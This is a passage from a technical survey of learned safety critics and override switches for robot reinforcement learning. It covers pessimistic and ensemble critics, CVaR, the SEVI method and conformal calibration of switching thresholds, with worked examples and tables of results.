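where $\pi_D(a \mid s)$ is how often the data contain action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the delivery robot's policy now crosses at a certain kerb 80 percent of the time, but crossed in only 20 percent of the recorded cases. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the estimate for crossing rises by 0.06 and the one for waiting falls by 0.015. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the estimate rises by 0.045.

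The method therefore aims at an inequality between averages,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi}\left[\hat Q(s,a)\right] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi}\left[Q^\pi(s,a)\right],$$

and the estimate for a particular action can still be too low. The size of the increase depends on how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, which is only a rough guide to where the critic is wrong. If waiting is the fallback, the training also widens the estimated gap between crossing and waiting by 0.075, so a rule based on that gap would cause more needless overrides.

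Bharadhwaj and colleagues' system draws 100 actions from the agent's policy and executes the one with the lowest estimated risk. It has no separate fallback, so it executes that action even if the estimated risk is above the threshold. Choosing the lowest of many estimates favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates, which partly undoes the conservative training.

### When the guarantee holds

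Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability of each updated policy is at most

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right).$$

Here $\chi$ is the failure probability the engineers permit, $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate of the risk advantage. The fraction inside the brackets accounts for the change in the policy. In it, $\delta$ limits the size of each update, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average risk advantage in any state. If $\Delta$ is large enough, the bound falls to $\chi$.

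This condition is very hard to meet. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and the paper's worst-case value of 2 for $\epsilon_C$, $\Delta$ must exceed 28, but the paper caps risk estimates at 1, so $\Delta$ cannot exceed 2. Smaller policy updates reduce the overestimate required, but they also make successive policies more alike, which shrinks the added term. The minimum value of $\lambda$ in the proof then grows without limit.

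The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. On simulated tasks such as steering around traps, pushing a block and walking on four legs, the method had up to 50% fewer failures during training than earlier methods, with similar or better reward. A system with an ensemble of critics also got failures down to almost none, but later in training. Even with $\chi = 0$, agents failed fairly often at first because the critic was still inaccurate.

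Stricter limits slowed learning, possibly because they ruled out safe actions. The main results report failures and reward, but not how often safe actions were ruled out.

### Chance in the world and ignorance in the model

Two kinds of uncertainty can affect a risk estimate. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. If drivers at a crossing stop for the robot seven times in ten, the risk of crossing is 0.30. A critic with enough data can learn that number exactly, but more data won't help it predict whether the next driver will stop.

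Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. If the critic has never trained on wet pavements, it may estimate the probability of a collision there as 0.30 when a collision is actually certain or impossible. More data would correct the estimate.

The risk estimate already accounts for randomness in outcomes, so a switch can compare it directly with the threshold. The critic's lack of knowledge makes the estimate unreliable, so some switches treat it as a separate reason to override the policy.

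### The spread of an ensemble

A common way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to train several critics from different random weights and compare their estimates. The critics should agree where the data determine the answer, but may extrapolate differently elsewhere. A switch can override the policy when the spread of the estimates exceeds a second threshold, as Xue and colleagues' driving teacher does, or it can add the spread to the estimate.

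Guo and colleagues use the second approach for a cost critic:

$$\hat Q^{\text{upper}}(s,a) = \text{mean}_i\, \hat Q_i(s,a) + k \cdot \text{std}_i\, \hat Q_i(s,a).$$

Suppose five critics estimate the risk of crossing at 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.15. The mean is 0.07 and the standard deviation is 0.046, so with $k = 1$ the upper bound is 0.116. A switch with a threshold of 0.10 would override the policy if it used the upper bound, but not if it used the mean. With two critics and $k = 1$, the upper bound equals the higher estimate, so the twin-critic remedy for underestimated cost is a special case of this formula.

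Guo and colleagues use the bound during training rather than to trigger overrides. When it is well below the cost limit, they train the policy for reward, and when it is well above, they train it to reduce cost. On four simulated speed-limit tasks, their policies stayed within the limit and earned good rewards. CPQ, an earlier method that also estimates cost pessimistically, earned almost no reward on one task and exceeded the limit more than fourteenfold on another. Pessimistic cost estimates can therefore reduce performance, and they do not ensure safety. Guo and colleagues' method differs from CPQ in several other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the upper bound.

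The spread measures only the part of the error that the critics do not share. Suppose each critic's error is typically 0.1, and the errors have a correlation of 0.9 because all the critics learned from the same data. The spread is then typically only 0.03, while the average of even a very large ensemble is still off by about 0.095. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) deals with independence between ensemble members, as its subtitle indicates.

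Cao and Bansal's slippery zone was an extreme case of such shared errors, because the data lacked information that different random weights can't supply.

### Averaging over the worst outcomes

An ordinary critic estimates the average outcome, while a distributional critic estimates the probability of each outcome in a range. A switch can then use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction of outcomes.

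Suppose an action leaves a safety margin of 0.2 nine times in ten and −0.3 otherwise. The average margin is 0.15, so a switch that overrides the base policy when the average is below zero would leave it in control. With the same threshold, a switch that used the average over the worst fifth of outcomes (−0.05) or the worst tenth (−0.3) would override it.

CVaR makes a switch more cautious about randomness in outcomes, but it does not measure the network's uncertainty about its own predictions. In an unfamiliar state, the network may predict a narrow range of outcomes around a wrong value.

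In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a CVaR switch on a simulated robot hand with 16 joints. The hand had to move a rubber duck into one target pose after another without dropping it. They trained the critic with the discounted reachability target, using a margin equal to 0.3 metres minus the distance between the duck and the hand. The fallback took over when the CVaR of the proposed action fell to almost zero.

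| Share of worst outcomes averaged | Goals reached | Goals with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| No switch | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 90.8% | 9.4% |
| 30% | 87.8% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 86.1% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 79.3% | 8.2% |
| 5% | 60.6% | 5.7% |

The three least cautious settings did not prevent drops, and they reduced the number of goals reached. The most cautious setting reduced drops by 3.4 percentage points and goals reached by 31.5 percentage points, so the hand missed about nine more goals for each drop it avoided.

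The hard switch was part of the problem, because it left useful information in the critic's estimates unused. Chuang and colleagues also tried the critic with the smooth filter from Oh and colleagues' racing study. This filter changes the proposed action only as much as its limit requires. With a moderate limit and a critic based on the worst 30 percent of outcomes, the smooth filter reached 87.4 percent of goals and dropped the duck 6.6 percent of the time. The hard switch reached nearly the same share of goals but dropped the duck 9.3 percent of the time.

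The fallback may also have contributed, because Chuang and colleagues trained it to maximise the average margin rather than the CVaR. The switch could therefore reject an action for its worst outcomes and replace it with one whose worst outcomes were no better.

A filter without a risk threshold worked best. Its policy adds a small correction to every action. It earns reward for each step the hand holds the object, and larger corrections reduce that reward. With this filter, the hand reached 91.3 percent of goals in the same simulation, with drops in 4.5 percent.

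On a physical hand with four objects, this residual filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals, but the share of goals reached fell from 95.2 to 91.5 percent. Chuang and colleagues observe that objects often slipped suddenly from grasps that looked stable. They suggest that constant small corrections may work better here than a switch because a switch has to predict the slip first.

### SEVI: estimating risk and evidence together

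*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trains one network to estimate both risk and epistemic uncertainty. The system protects a robot arm while its base policy is still learning.

The training target is again the discounted probability of failure. Shithil and Liu convert it to log-odds, which can take any value, and model it as a draw from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. For each state and action, the network outputs four numbers. The best guess for the mean is $m$, and $\nu$ acts like a count of the observations that support it. The other two, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, describe the likely variance. Converting $m$ back to a probability gives the risk estimate. The epistemic uncertainty is

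$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu\,(\alpha - 1)}.$$

The formula divides the expected variance of the noise, $\beta/(\alpha-1)$, by the amount of evidence, $\nu$. If that variance is 2, the uncertainty is 2 with $\nu = 1$ and 0.25 with $\nu = 8$. During training, an extra penalty discourages large $\nu$ and $\alpha$ where the prediction is wrong.

The fallback takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold. For the physical robot, Shithil and Liu used 50 successful and 50 failed runs to set the thresholds at 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. They trained the fallback on human operators' remote-control demonstrations of recovery from states close to failure.

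In one test, they trained the critic on 10, 50 and 100 percent of 200 runs from the same failure region. Its uncertainty on new runs from that region fell as the share grew, as it should if it reflects a lack of training data.

The uncertainty measure is less well supported far from the training data, because the penalty applies only to recorded states and actions and nothing in the loss forces $\nu$ to be small elsewhere. The training target also includes the risk estimate for the next step but not that estimate's uncertainty, so a familiar action that leads to unfamiliar states can have low uncertainty.

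### Three tasks, familiar and changed

Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on two simulated tasks and a physical one. In Block Plucking, the arm removes the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. In Transport Nut, it carries a square nut to a peg and fits it on. In USB Insertion, a physical arm plugs a connector into a slot while avoiding parts of a motherboard and excessive force.

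The researchers created a distribution shift by changing the appearance and layout of the simulated scenes and, for the USB task, adding distracting objects and moving the cables. They then measured how well each critic recognised unsafe runs, using balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of unsafe runs flagged and the share of safe runs not flagged, so 0.5 is chance.

| Task under shift | Critic | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs not flagged | Balanced accuracy |
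|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Plucking | Point estimate | 61% | 71% | 0.66 |
| | Ensemble | 63% | 85% | 0.74 |
| | SEVI | 73% | 88% | 0.80 |
| Transport Nut | Point estimate | 38% | 59% | 0.49 |
| | Ensemble | 34% | 85% | 0.59 |
| | SEVI | 48% | 83% | 0.65 |
| USB Insertion | Point estimate | 51% | 65% | 0.58 |
| | Ensemble | 43% | 85% | 0.64 |
| | SEVI | 57% | 91% | 0.74 |

SEVI flagged more unsafe runs than the point-estimate critic on every task and raised fewer false alarms. Lowering a threshold can't reduce false alarms, so this is an improvement in accuracy. A version of SEVI that used only the risk estimate did about as badly as the point-estimate critic, so the improvement came from the uncertainty output.

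The ensemble outperformed the point-estimate critic almost entirely because it raised fewer false alarms. It also flagged fewer unsafe runs on two of the three tasks, possibly because its members shared the same errors or because its alarm was set to be less sensitive.

SEVI still missed between 27 and 52 percent of unsafe runs under shift. On USB Insertion, it flagged 82 percent of unsafe runs and 14 percent of safe ones in familiar conditions, but 57 and 9 percent under shift. It raised fewer alarms for both kinds of run, although a critic whose uncertainty rises in unfamiliar conditions should raise more. Any increase in its uncertainty was evidently too small to make up for the dangers its risk estimate missed.

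### Fewer unsafe events during learning

Shithil and Liu then used the critics to trigger overrides while the base policy learned. All the switched systems had the same fallback, so the comparison isolates the effect of the critic and its rule. Each table entry gives the number of unsafe events during training, followed by the final policy's success rate.

| Task | No switch | Point-estimate critic | SEVI, risk only | SEVI |
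|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Plucking | 270; 67% | 220; 75% | 234; 77% | 154; 81% |
| Transport Nut | 450; 52% | 358; 61% | 360; 63% | 310; 67% |
| USB Insertion | 56; 71% | 35; 68% | 32; 66% | 15; 83% |

Compared with the point-estimate critic, SEVI reduced unsafe events by 30 percent on Block Plucking, 13 percent on Transport Nut and 57 percent on USB Insertion. Across the three tasks, triggering on both risk and uncertainty led to 23.5 percent fewer unsafe events than triggering on risk alone and 31.1 percent fewer than triggering on uncertainty alone. Uncertainty was therefore a useful addition to the risk estimate but not a replacement for it.

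The higher success rates suggest that needless overrides did not hold back learning, although the study does not count them directly. Its false-alarm rates apply to whole runs, and a run that fails can also contain needless overrides. The physical results come from only three training sessions of three hours per method, but the difference in unsafe events is much larger than the variation between sessions.

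SEVI is also faster than an ensemble, taking 2.6 milliseconds per decision on the USB task compared with 8.2, but the difference hardly matters for an arm that acts ten times a second. Its earlier warnings are more useful because they leave the fallback more time to act. On average, SEVI detected unsafe USB runs 26% of the way through, compared with 37% for the ensemble.

### Uncertainty about the fallback

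High uncertainty about the base policy's action does not show that the fallback would do better. SEVI checks only the proposed action and trains the fallback to reduce estimated risk without regard to uncertainty. If unfamiliar lighting makes every estimate unreliable, an override replaces one action of unknown risk with another. The fallback may also stay in control as long as the lighting is unfamiliar, much as Cao and Bansal's robot arm often stalled under a filter based on ensemble disagreement.

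Collecting data on the fallback addresses this directly. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) let the fallback act in some training episodes so that the critic also learns the consequences of the fallback's actions. Their filter corrects the base policy's actions and includes a margin for caution.

They tested it on a point that accelerates along a line and has to stay within limits. The filter kept every run safe from starting states where safety was possible. When they replaced the fallback's episodes with more episodes of the filtered base policy, the average share of safe runs fell to 83.9 percent. The same change lowered the share from 100 to 97.7 percent on a simulated driving task. Results on the first task varied widely between three training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But on both tasks, the filter's caution did not fully make up for the missing fallback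 data.

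## Setting the override threshold from observed errors

A pessimistic critic's caution comes from a training penalty or from a margin that engineers choose by hand. Engineers can instead measure the critic's past errors and use them to set the switching threshold. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one, does this with a guarantee that holds no matter how inaccurate the critic is. The guarantee's usefulness for switching depends on which error it bounds and where the past errors came from.

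### A bound from nine errors

Split conformal prediction needs a calibration set, which consists of cases that the critic did not train on and for which engineers know the right answer. Suppose they start the delivery robot in nine randomly chosen states, let the fallback act from each and record the safety margin it achieves. They then compute by how many metres the critic overestimated each margin, counting underestimates as zero. In order of size, the nine errors are

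$$0,\ 0.02,\ 0.05,\ 0.08,\ 0.10,\ 0.20,\ 0.30,\ 0.40,\ 0.90.$$

If a tenth state comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being at most 0.40, the eighth smallest of the nine errors above. Engineers who accept an error rate $\alpha$ of 20 percent can subtract 0.40 from every estimate, so the fallback takes over when the estimate falls to 0.40 instead of zero.

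With $n$ cases, the bound is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest error. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and nine cases, that rank is 10, which exceeds the number of errors, so no finite bound exists. A finite bound at a 5 percent error rate requires at least 19 cases.

The 80 percent is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have drawn. A sample of nine states could easily contain only easy ones, and there is a 5 percent chance that the resulting bound holds for fewer than 57 percent of new states. With 999 states in the sample, the 57 percent rises to about 78 percent. The 80 percent is also an average over states. If four fifths of the states are far from the road, the bound could hold in all of them and fail in every state near the kerb, where it matters most for the switch.

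### Why a switch breaks the assumption

The rank argument requires the cases, including the new one, to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Successive states in a run are not exchangeable, because the critic's errors at neighbouring steps are correlated. Tabbara and colleagues, who calibrated their overtaking switch this way, avoided the dependence by taking only one state from each run.

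Changing the threshold also breaks exchangeability, because raising it from zero to 0.40 can lead the robot to states unlike the nine in the calibration set. Engineers could recalibrate in those states, but the new threshold would lead the robot to yet other states.

### Testing the fallback across a region

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, calibrate before deployment and test the fallback alone. Their critics come from DeepReach, a method that trains a network to satisfy the equation for the safety margin in systems too complex to solve exactly. They take all states whose estimated margin is above some level, draw $N$ states from this region, simulate the fallback from each and count the $k$ runs that fail. With confidence $1-\beta$, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the region is unsafe if

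$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the unsafe share were exactly $\varepsilon$. When $k = 0$, it reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, so 4,603 runs without a failure are enough to conclude with 99 percent confidence that at most one state in a thousand is unsafe.

In a simulation of three cars that must not collide, Lin and Bansal found 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs. They could therefore be 90 percent confident that at least 99.979 percent of the certified region was safe. Their earlier method allowed no failures, so a few outliers could shrink the certified region greatly. Lowering the certified safety level from 99.999 to 99.974 percent increased the region's volume from 0.56 to 0.81. If a switch hands over control at the region's edge, a larger region means fewer needless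 overrides.

They also trained the critic further on the margins the fallback had actually achieved in simulation, penalising overestimates a thousand times as heavily as underestimates. For a rocket that has to land without entering no-go zones, the original critic gave no region that was 99.99 percent safe, while the retrained critic gave one with a volume of 0.19.

The guarantee applies to a state drawn at random from the region, in a simulator with the right dynamics. But a switch hands over control at the region's edge, where the critic's estimates are lowest and failures are probably most common. Suppose 0.02 percent of the region is unsafe, and all the unsafe states lie in an outer layer that makes up 1 percent of the region's volume. Then 2 percent of the layer where every override starts is unsafe.

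### A threshold on uncertainty

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, calibrate a different quantity, the world model's epistemic uncertainty. Like Cao and Bansal, they train a safety critic inside a world model. To guard against the model's mistakes, they count any imagined step with too much epistemic uncertainty as a failure, so the critic learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as obstacles. They measure this uncertainty by taking the total uncertainty of an ensemble's combined prediction and subtracting the randomness that the individual networks predict.

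To set the uncertainty threshold, they treat each calibration run as a single case, which allows the steps within a run to depend on one another. For each run, they find the uncertainty level that only a small share of its steps exceeds, for example 5 percent. They then apply the conformal rule to these levels to get the threshold. With an error rate of 5 percent, a new run from the same source has at least a 95 percent chance of exceeding the threshold on no more than 5 percent of its steps.

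This limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but not how often a dangerous, unfamiliar step is mistaken for a familiar one. In one test, a simulated car had to stay out of an area that the car never entered in the training data. The critic recognised 95 percent of the unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43 percent with a threshold 0.3 higher. The guarantee also holds for the higher threshold, because even fewer familiar steps exceed it. Seo and colleagues describe their guarantee as covering a component, not the whole system.

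In another test of the filter, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Failures fell from 41 percent without a filter to 30 percent with a critic that ignored uncertainty, and to 20 percent with the full method. The full method overrode the base policy at 38 percent of steps and left 8 percent of runs unfinished, compared with 7 percent and 1 percent for the simpler critic. A version that did not separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness reduced failures to 18 percent but left 28 percent of runs unfinished.

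### Adjusting the bound while the system runs

A threshold that engineers fix in advance cannot respond to a wet pavement. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the bound after every step and need no assumption about the data. At step $t$, the system uses the bound for a working error rate $\alpha_t$ and then observes whether the actual error exceeded it. If so, $\text{err}_t$ is 1, otherwise 0. The next working rate is

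$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. A lower working rate gives a wider bound. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, an error above the bound lowers the working rate by 0.04 and any other step raises it by 0.01. The rate therefore stays level when one step in five exceeds the bound.

The proof takes only a few lines. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the bound becomes infinite, no error can exceed it and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it rises above 1, the method makes every step count as an error and $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore always stays between $-\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps then gives

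$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

If the working rate starts at 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.05, the right-hand side is $17/T$, which is 0.34 after 50 steps and 0.017 after 1,000. In Gibbs and Candès's tests on stock prices, a fixed method's bounds failed for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive bounds stayed close to their target error rate.

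*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the ordinary one, because it holds only on average over the data stream. A method could satisfy it without using the critic at all, by setting an infinite bound at four of every five steps and an impossibly tight one at the fifth.

### Adaptive Conformal Filtering

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, turned this update into a switching rule called Adaptive Conformal Filtering. Their critic estimates safety margins from a compressed camera image $y_t$ and trains on the reachability target, with $\gamma = 0.98$. After the system takes action $u_t$ and receives the next image, it can compute that target for the step just taken:

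$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\,\ell_t + \gamma \min\{\ell_t,\ \hat V(y_{t+1})\},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the distance to failure at step $t$. The score is the amount by which the critic's earlier estimate exceeded the target:

$$S_t = \max\{\hat Q(y_t,u_t) - R_t,\ 0\}.$$

The score is one-sided because underestimates do not cause missed overrides. The filter keeps all past scores and uses their $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile, $q_t$, as the bound. If $S_t$ exceeds $q_t$, the step counts as an error, and $\alpha_t$ changes by the rule above. The filter then computes the new quantile $q_{t+1}$ and lets the base policy act only if

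$$\hat Q(y_{t+1}, a_{\text{base}}) > q_{t+1} + \gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\,\ell_{t+1}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the lowest estimated margin that engineers will accept in the next state. The last two terms convert this minimum into a minimum for the current estimate. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and an obstacle 10 units away, they add up to about 0.30. If the recent scores give a quantile of 0.50, the switching threshold is 0.80, and it rises further if the critic keeps overestimating. Once $\alpha_t$ falls below $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of recorded scores, the quantile becomes infinite and the fallback takes over regardless of the critic's estimate. Five errors in a row are enough to bring $\alpha_t$ this low from a working rate of 0.2.

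The theorem concerns a lower bound on the next state's estimated margin,

$$B_t = \frac{\hat Q(y_t,u_t) - q_t - (1-\gamma)\,\ell_t}{\gamma}.$$

If step $t$ is not an error, $R_t$ is at least $\hat Q(y_t,u_t) - q_t$. By its definition, $R_t$ is also at most $(1-\gamma)\ell_t + \gamma \hat V(y_{t+1})$. Combining the two inequalities gives $\hat V(y_{t+1}) \ge B_t$. Since errors make up a share $\alpha$ of the steps at most, apart from a term that shrinks as $1/T$,

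$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat V(y_{t+1}) \ge B_t\right] \ \ge\ 1 - \alpha + O\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\right).$$

### Fewer unsafe steps, and few goals

Huriot and colleagues first tested the filter on a simple simulated car that steers towards a goal, ignoring two obstacles. They trained the critic at a constant speed, then tested it with the speed varying at random between zero and twice that value, with disturbed steering, or with both. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each, with $\alpha = 0.2$. A step counts as unsafe when the critic's estimated margin falls below the accepted minimum.

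| Conditions | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, adaptive | Fallback steps, fixed threshold | Fallback steps, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed varies | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering varies | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both vary | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The car reached its goal five times in every run, so the additional overrides cost almost nothing. CarGoal, a task from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, was much harder. A car has to reach one goal after another among fixed and movable obstacles, using only camera images. Its base policy had trained for reward alone. These are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

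| Switch | Unsafe steps | Fallback steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.4 | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.3 | 40.2 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the adaptive switch had one seventh as many unsafe steps as the fixed one. But with either switch, the car reached only about one goal per run instead of six. Most of this loss came from having a switch at all, since the fallback controlled the car more than 40 percent of the time under both rules.

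The comparison does not isolate the effect of adapting the threshold. Huriot and colleagues chose 0.01 for the fixed threshold as the best balance between safety and goals. With an obstacle one unit away, the adaptive threshold is about 0.03 because of its distance term, even if the critic has made no errors, so a fixed threshold of 0.03 might have achieved part of the improvement. However, the adaptive switch with $\alpha = 0.5$ used the fallback about as often as the fixed switch and still had far fewer unsafe steps, which suggests that it switched at better moments.

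### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits how often the critic's next estimate falls below a bound computed from its previous one. It does not limit collisions, and the results do not measure them either, because the estimates that control the switch also determine which steps count as unsafe. If the critic overestimates the margin throughout some corner of the course, a crash there would count as a series of safe steps. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft. They argue that the filter still helps if errors in the estimate tend to coincide with real losses of safety, which is plausible but not tested in their experiments.

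The average also includes steps taken by the fallback, so the errors may all fall on the base policy's steps. The theorem therefore does not support the paper's conclusion that at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the base policy's steps will meet the safety requirement in the long run. In CarGoal with $\alpha = 0.5$, the base policy acted at about 562 of 1,000 steps. The theorem allows 500 errors, which could affect 89 percent of the base policy's steps. The actual record was much better, so the theorem does not explain it.

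A long period of cautious estimates can also slow the filter's reaction. Once $\alpha_t$ exceeds 1, the filter sets $q_t$ to zero, so any step without an overestimate raises $\alpha_t$ further. If the critic goes 500 steps without overestimating before the robot enters a slippery area, $\alpha_t$ will have reached 5.2 unless engineers cap it. It then takes 105 errors in a row to bring $\alpha_t$ back to 1, and the errors do not raise the threshold until it gets there.

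### Consistent estimates can be wrong

The score compares two of the critic's estimates, so an error they share largely cancels. If a critic is 5 units too high everywhere, its present estimate is too high by 5 and the target, which includes the next estimate discounted by $\gamma$, is too high by $5\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.98$, the score is off by only $(1-0.98) \times 5 = 0.1$.

Suppose a car is 10 units from an obstacle and moving too fast to avoid hitting it. The true margin is −0.78 for its action and −1 for the next state. The critic's estimates are 4.22 and 4, so the target is $0.02 \times 10 + 0.98 \times 4 = 4.12$ and the score is 0.10. If the earlier scores were similar, the switching threshold is about 0.40. The action's estimated margin of 4.22 is more than ten times the threshold, so the base policy keeps control.

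The reachability target does expose some constant errors, because it can never exceed the current distance to failure. Suppose the car is safely 2 units from an obstacle, so the target is 2, but the critic estimates 7. The score is then 5, and enough such steps would raise the threshold above 5 and correct the error. But a critic may be accurate in those states and 5 units too high only on the approach to a particular hazard. The limit on the target then exposes the error only once the obstacle is closer than the critic's estimate of about 4, long after the crash became unavoidable.

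Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied this problem for critics that estimate expected return. They distinguish the value error $\Delta$, the estimate minus the true value, from the Bellman error, the estimate minus the average of its one-step target. The two are related by

$$\text{Bellman error}(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right].$$

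Value errors of +1 or −1 at random give an average absolute Bellman error of 1. A constant value error of 100 gives the same result when $\gamma = 0.99$. At that discount factor, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with value errors whose average size is anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

They found the same mismatch in trained critics for simulated robots. One training method minimised the Bellman error directly, while another repeatedly fitted the critic to targets from a frozen copy of itself. On a humanoid robot with the noisiest data, the direct method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its value estimates were off by 63 percent of the average true value. The other method had a Bellman error of 484, but its estimates were off by only 10 percent.

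Bellman errors were more informative when the data came from the policy whose value the critic estimated. Among critics trained by the same method, a lower Bellman error then went with a lower value error. An override switch seldom has such data, because its critic estimates what the fallback could achieve, while the system observes only the base policy's steps as long as that policy is in control. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the data are missing even one transition that the evaluated policy would go through, infinitely many wrong value functions fit the data with no Bellman error. For example, a critic that overestimates how well a robot's brakes work on wet pavement can have no Bellman error as long as the robot doesn't brake there.

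Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, replied that researchers had abandoned Bellman errors too soon. They used these errors to choose among many critics trained on the same log. Because a single observed outcome contains random noise, they trained a second network to predict the average target and compared each critic with that prediction. On four Atari games, the five policies they selected scored 65 to 95 percent on a scale from the worst possible selection to the best, while selections based on uncorrected errors scored 47 to 87 percent.

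Their theory shows why this success does not carry over easily to a switch. If every state-action pair makes up at least a fraction $\psi$ of the data, the value error is at most the Bellman error times $1/(\sqrt{\psi}\,(1-\gamma))$. With $\psi = 0.0001$ and $\gamma = 0.98$, that factor is 5,000, so a Bellman error of 0.1 guarantees only that the value error is at most 500. If any state-action pair is missing from the data, the theorem gives no bound. Setting a threshold also requires knowing how far the chosen critic is from the truth, which is harder than choosing the best of 100 critics.

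Adaptive Conformal Filtering keeps the noise that Zitovsky and colleagues remove. When the outcome of an action is partly random, even a perfect critic overestimates the target at some steps. The filter cannot distinguish this from a real error, so it raises its threshold and causes needless overrides.

### Calibrating on failures

To limit missed overrides directly, engineers need runs in which the base policy failed, and they need to know the last step at which the fallback could have prevented each failure. In a simulator, they can find that step by restarting the run from successive steps with the fallback in control. They exclude failures that the fallback could not have prevented at any step. For each remaining failure, they record the highest risk estimate up to and including that last step, because a higher estimate afterward would have come too late to prevent the failure.

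Suppose engineers have 19 such failures and the lowest recorded peak is 0.04. If the fallback takes over whenever the estimate reaches 0.04, it would have acted in time in all 19 runs. By the argument about ranks, the next failure of this kind has a 1 in 20 chance of a lower peak, in which case the fallback would not take over.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used this approach for warning systems in driving and robotic grasping, and showed that a miss rate of $\varepsilon$ requires only about $1/\varepsilon$ examples. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the exact minimum miss rate for $N$ unsafe runs as $1/(N+1)$, which is 3.8 percent for the 25 unsafe runs it used for a simulated quadcopter.

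These rates are again averages over possible calibration sets. With 19 failures, there is a 5 percent chance that the true miss rate exceeds 14.6 percent. Engineers need 59 failures to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 5 percent, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1 percent.

Exchangeability is less of a problem here than when engineers calibrate on single states. Until the first override, a switched system behaves exactly like the base policy, whatever the threshold. Runs of the base policy alone therefore represent the switched system correctly up to that point, provided the conditions are the same. Once the fallback has acted and returned control, the robot may be in a state that no calibration run contained, and the guarantee no longer applies.

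A threshold low enough to catch every recorded failure may also interrupt most successful runs, so engineers also have to count the successful runs it interrupts. In the quadcopter study, warnings based on both safe and unsafe runs included fewer false alarms than warnings based on unsafe runs alone, with the same guaranteed miss rate.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses no value function and sets its thresholds only from successful runs. It compares a robot's camera images and planned movements with those from earlier successful runs and calls a human operator when they repeatedly differ too much. The thresholds are quantiles of these differences on held-out successful demonstrations. Successful runs are easy to collect, but calibrating on them, as Seo and colleagues also do, can only measure how often false alarms occur.

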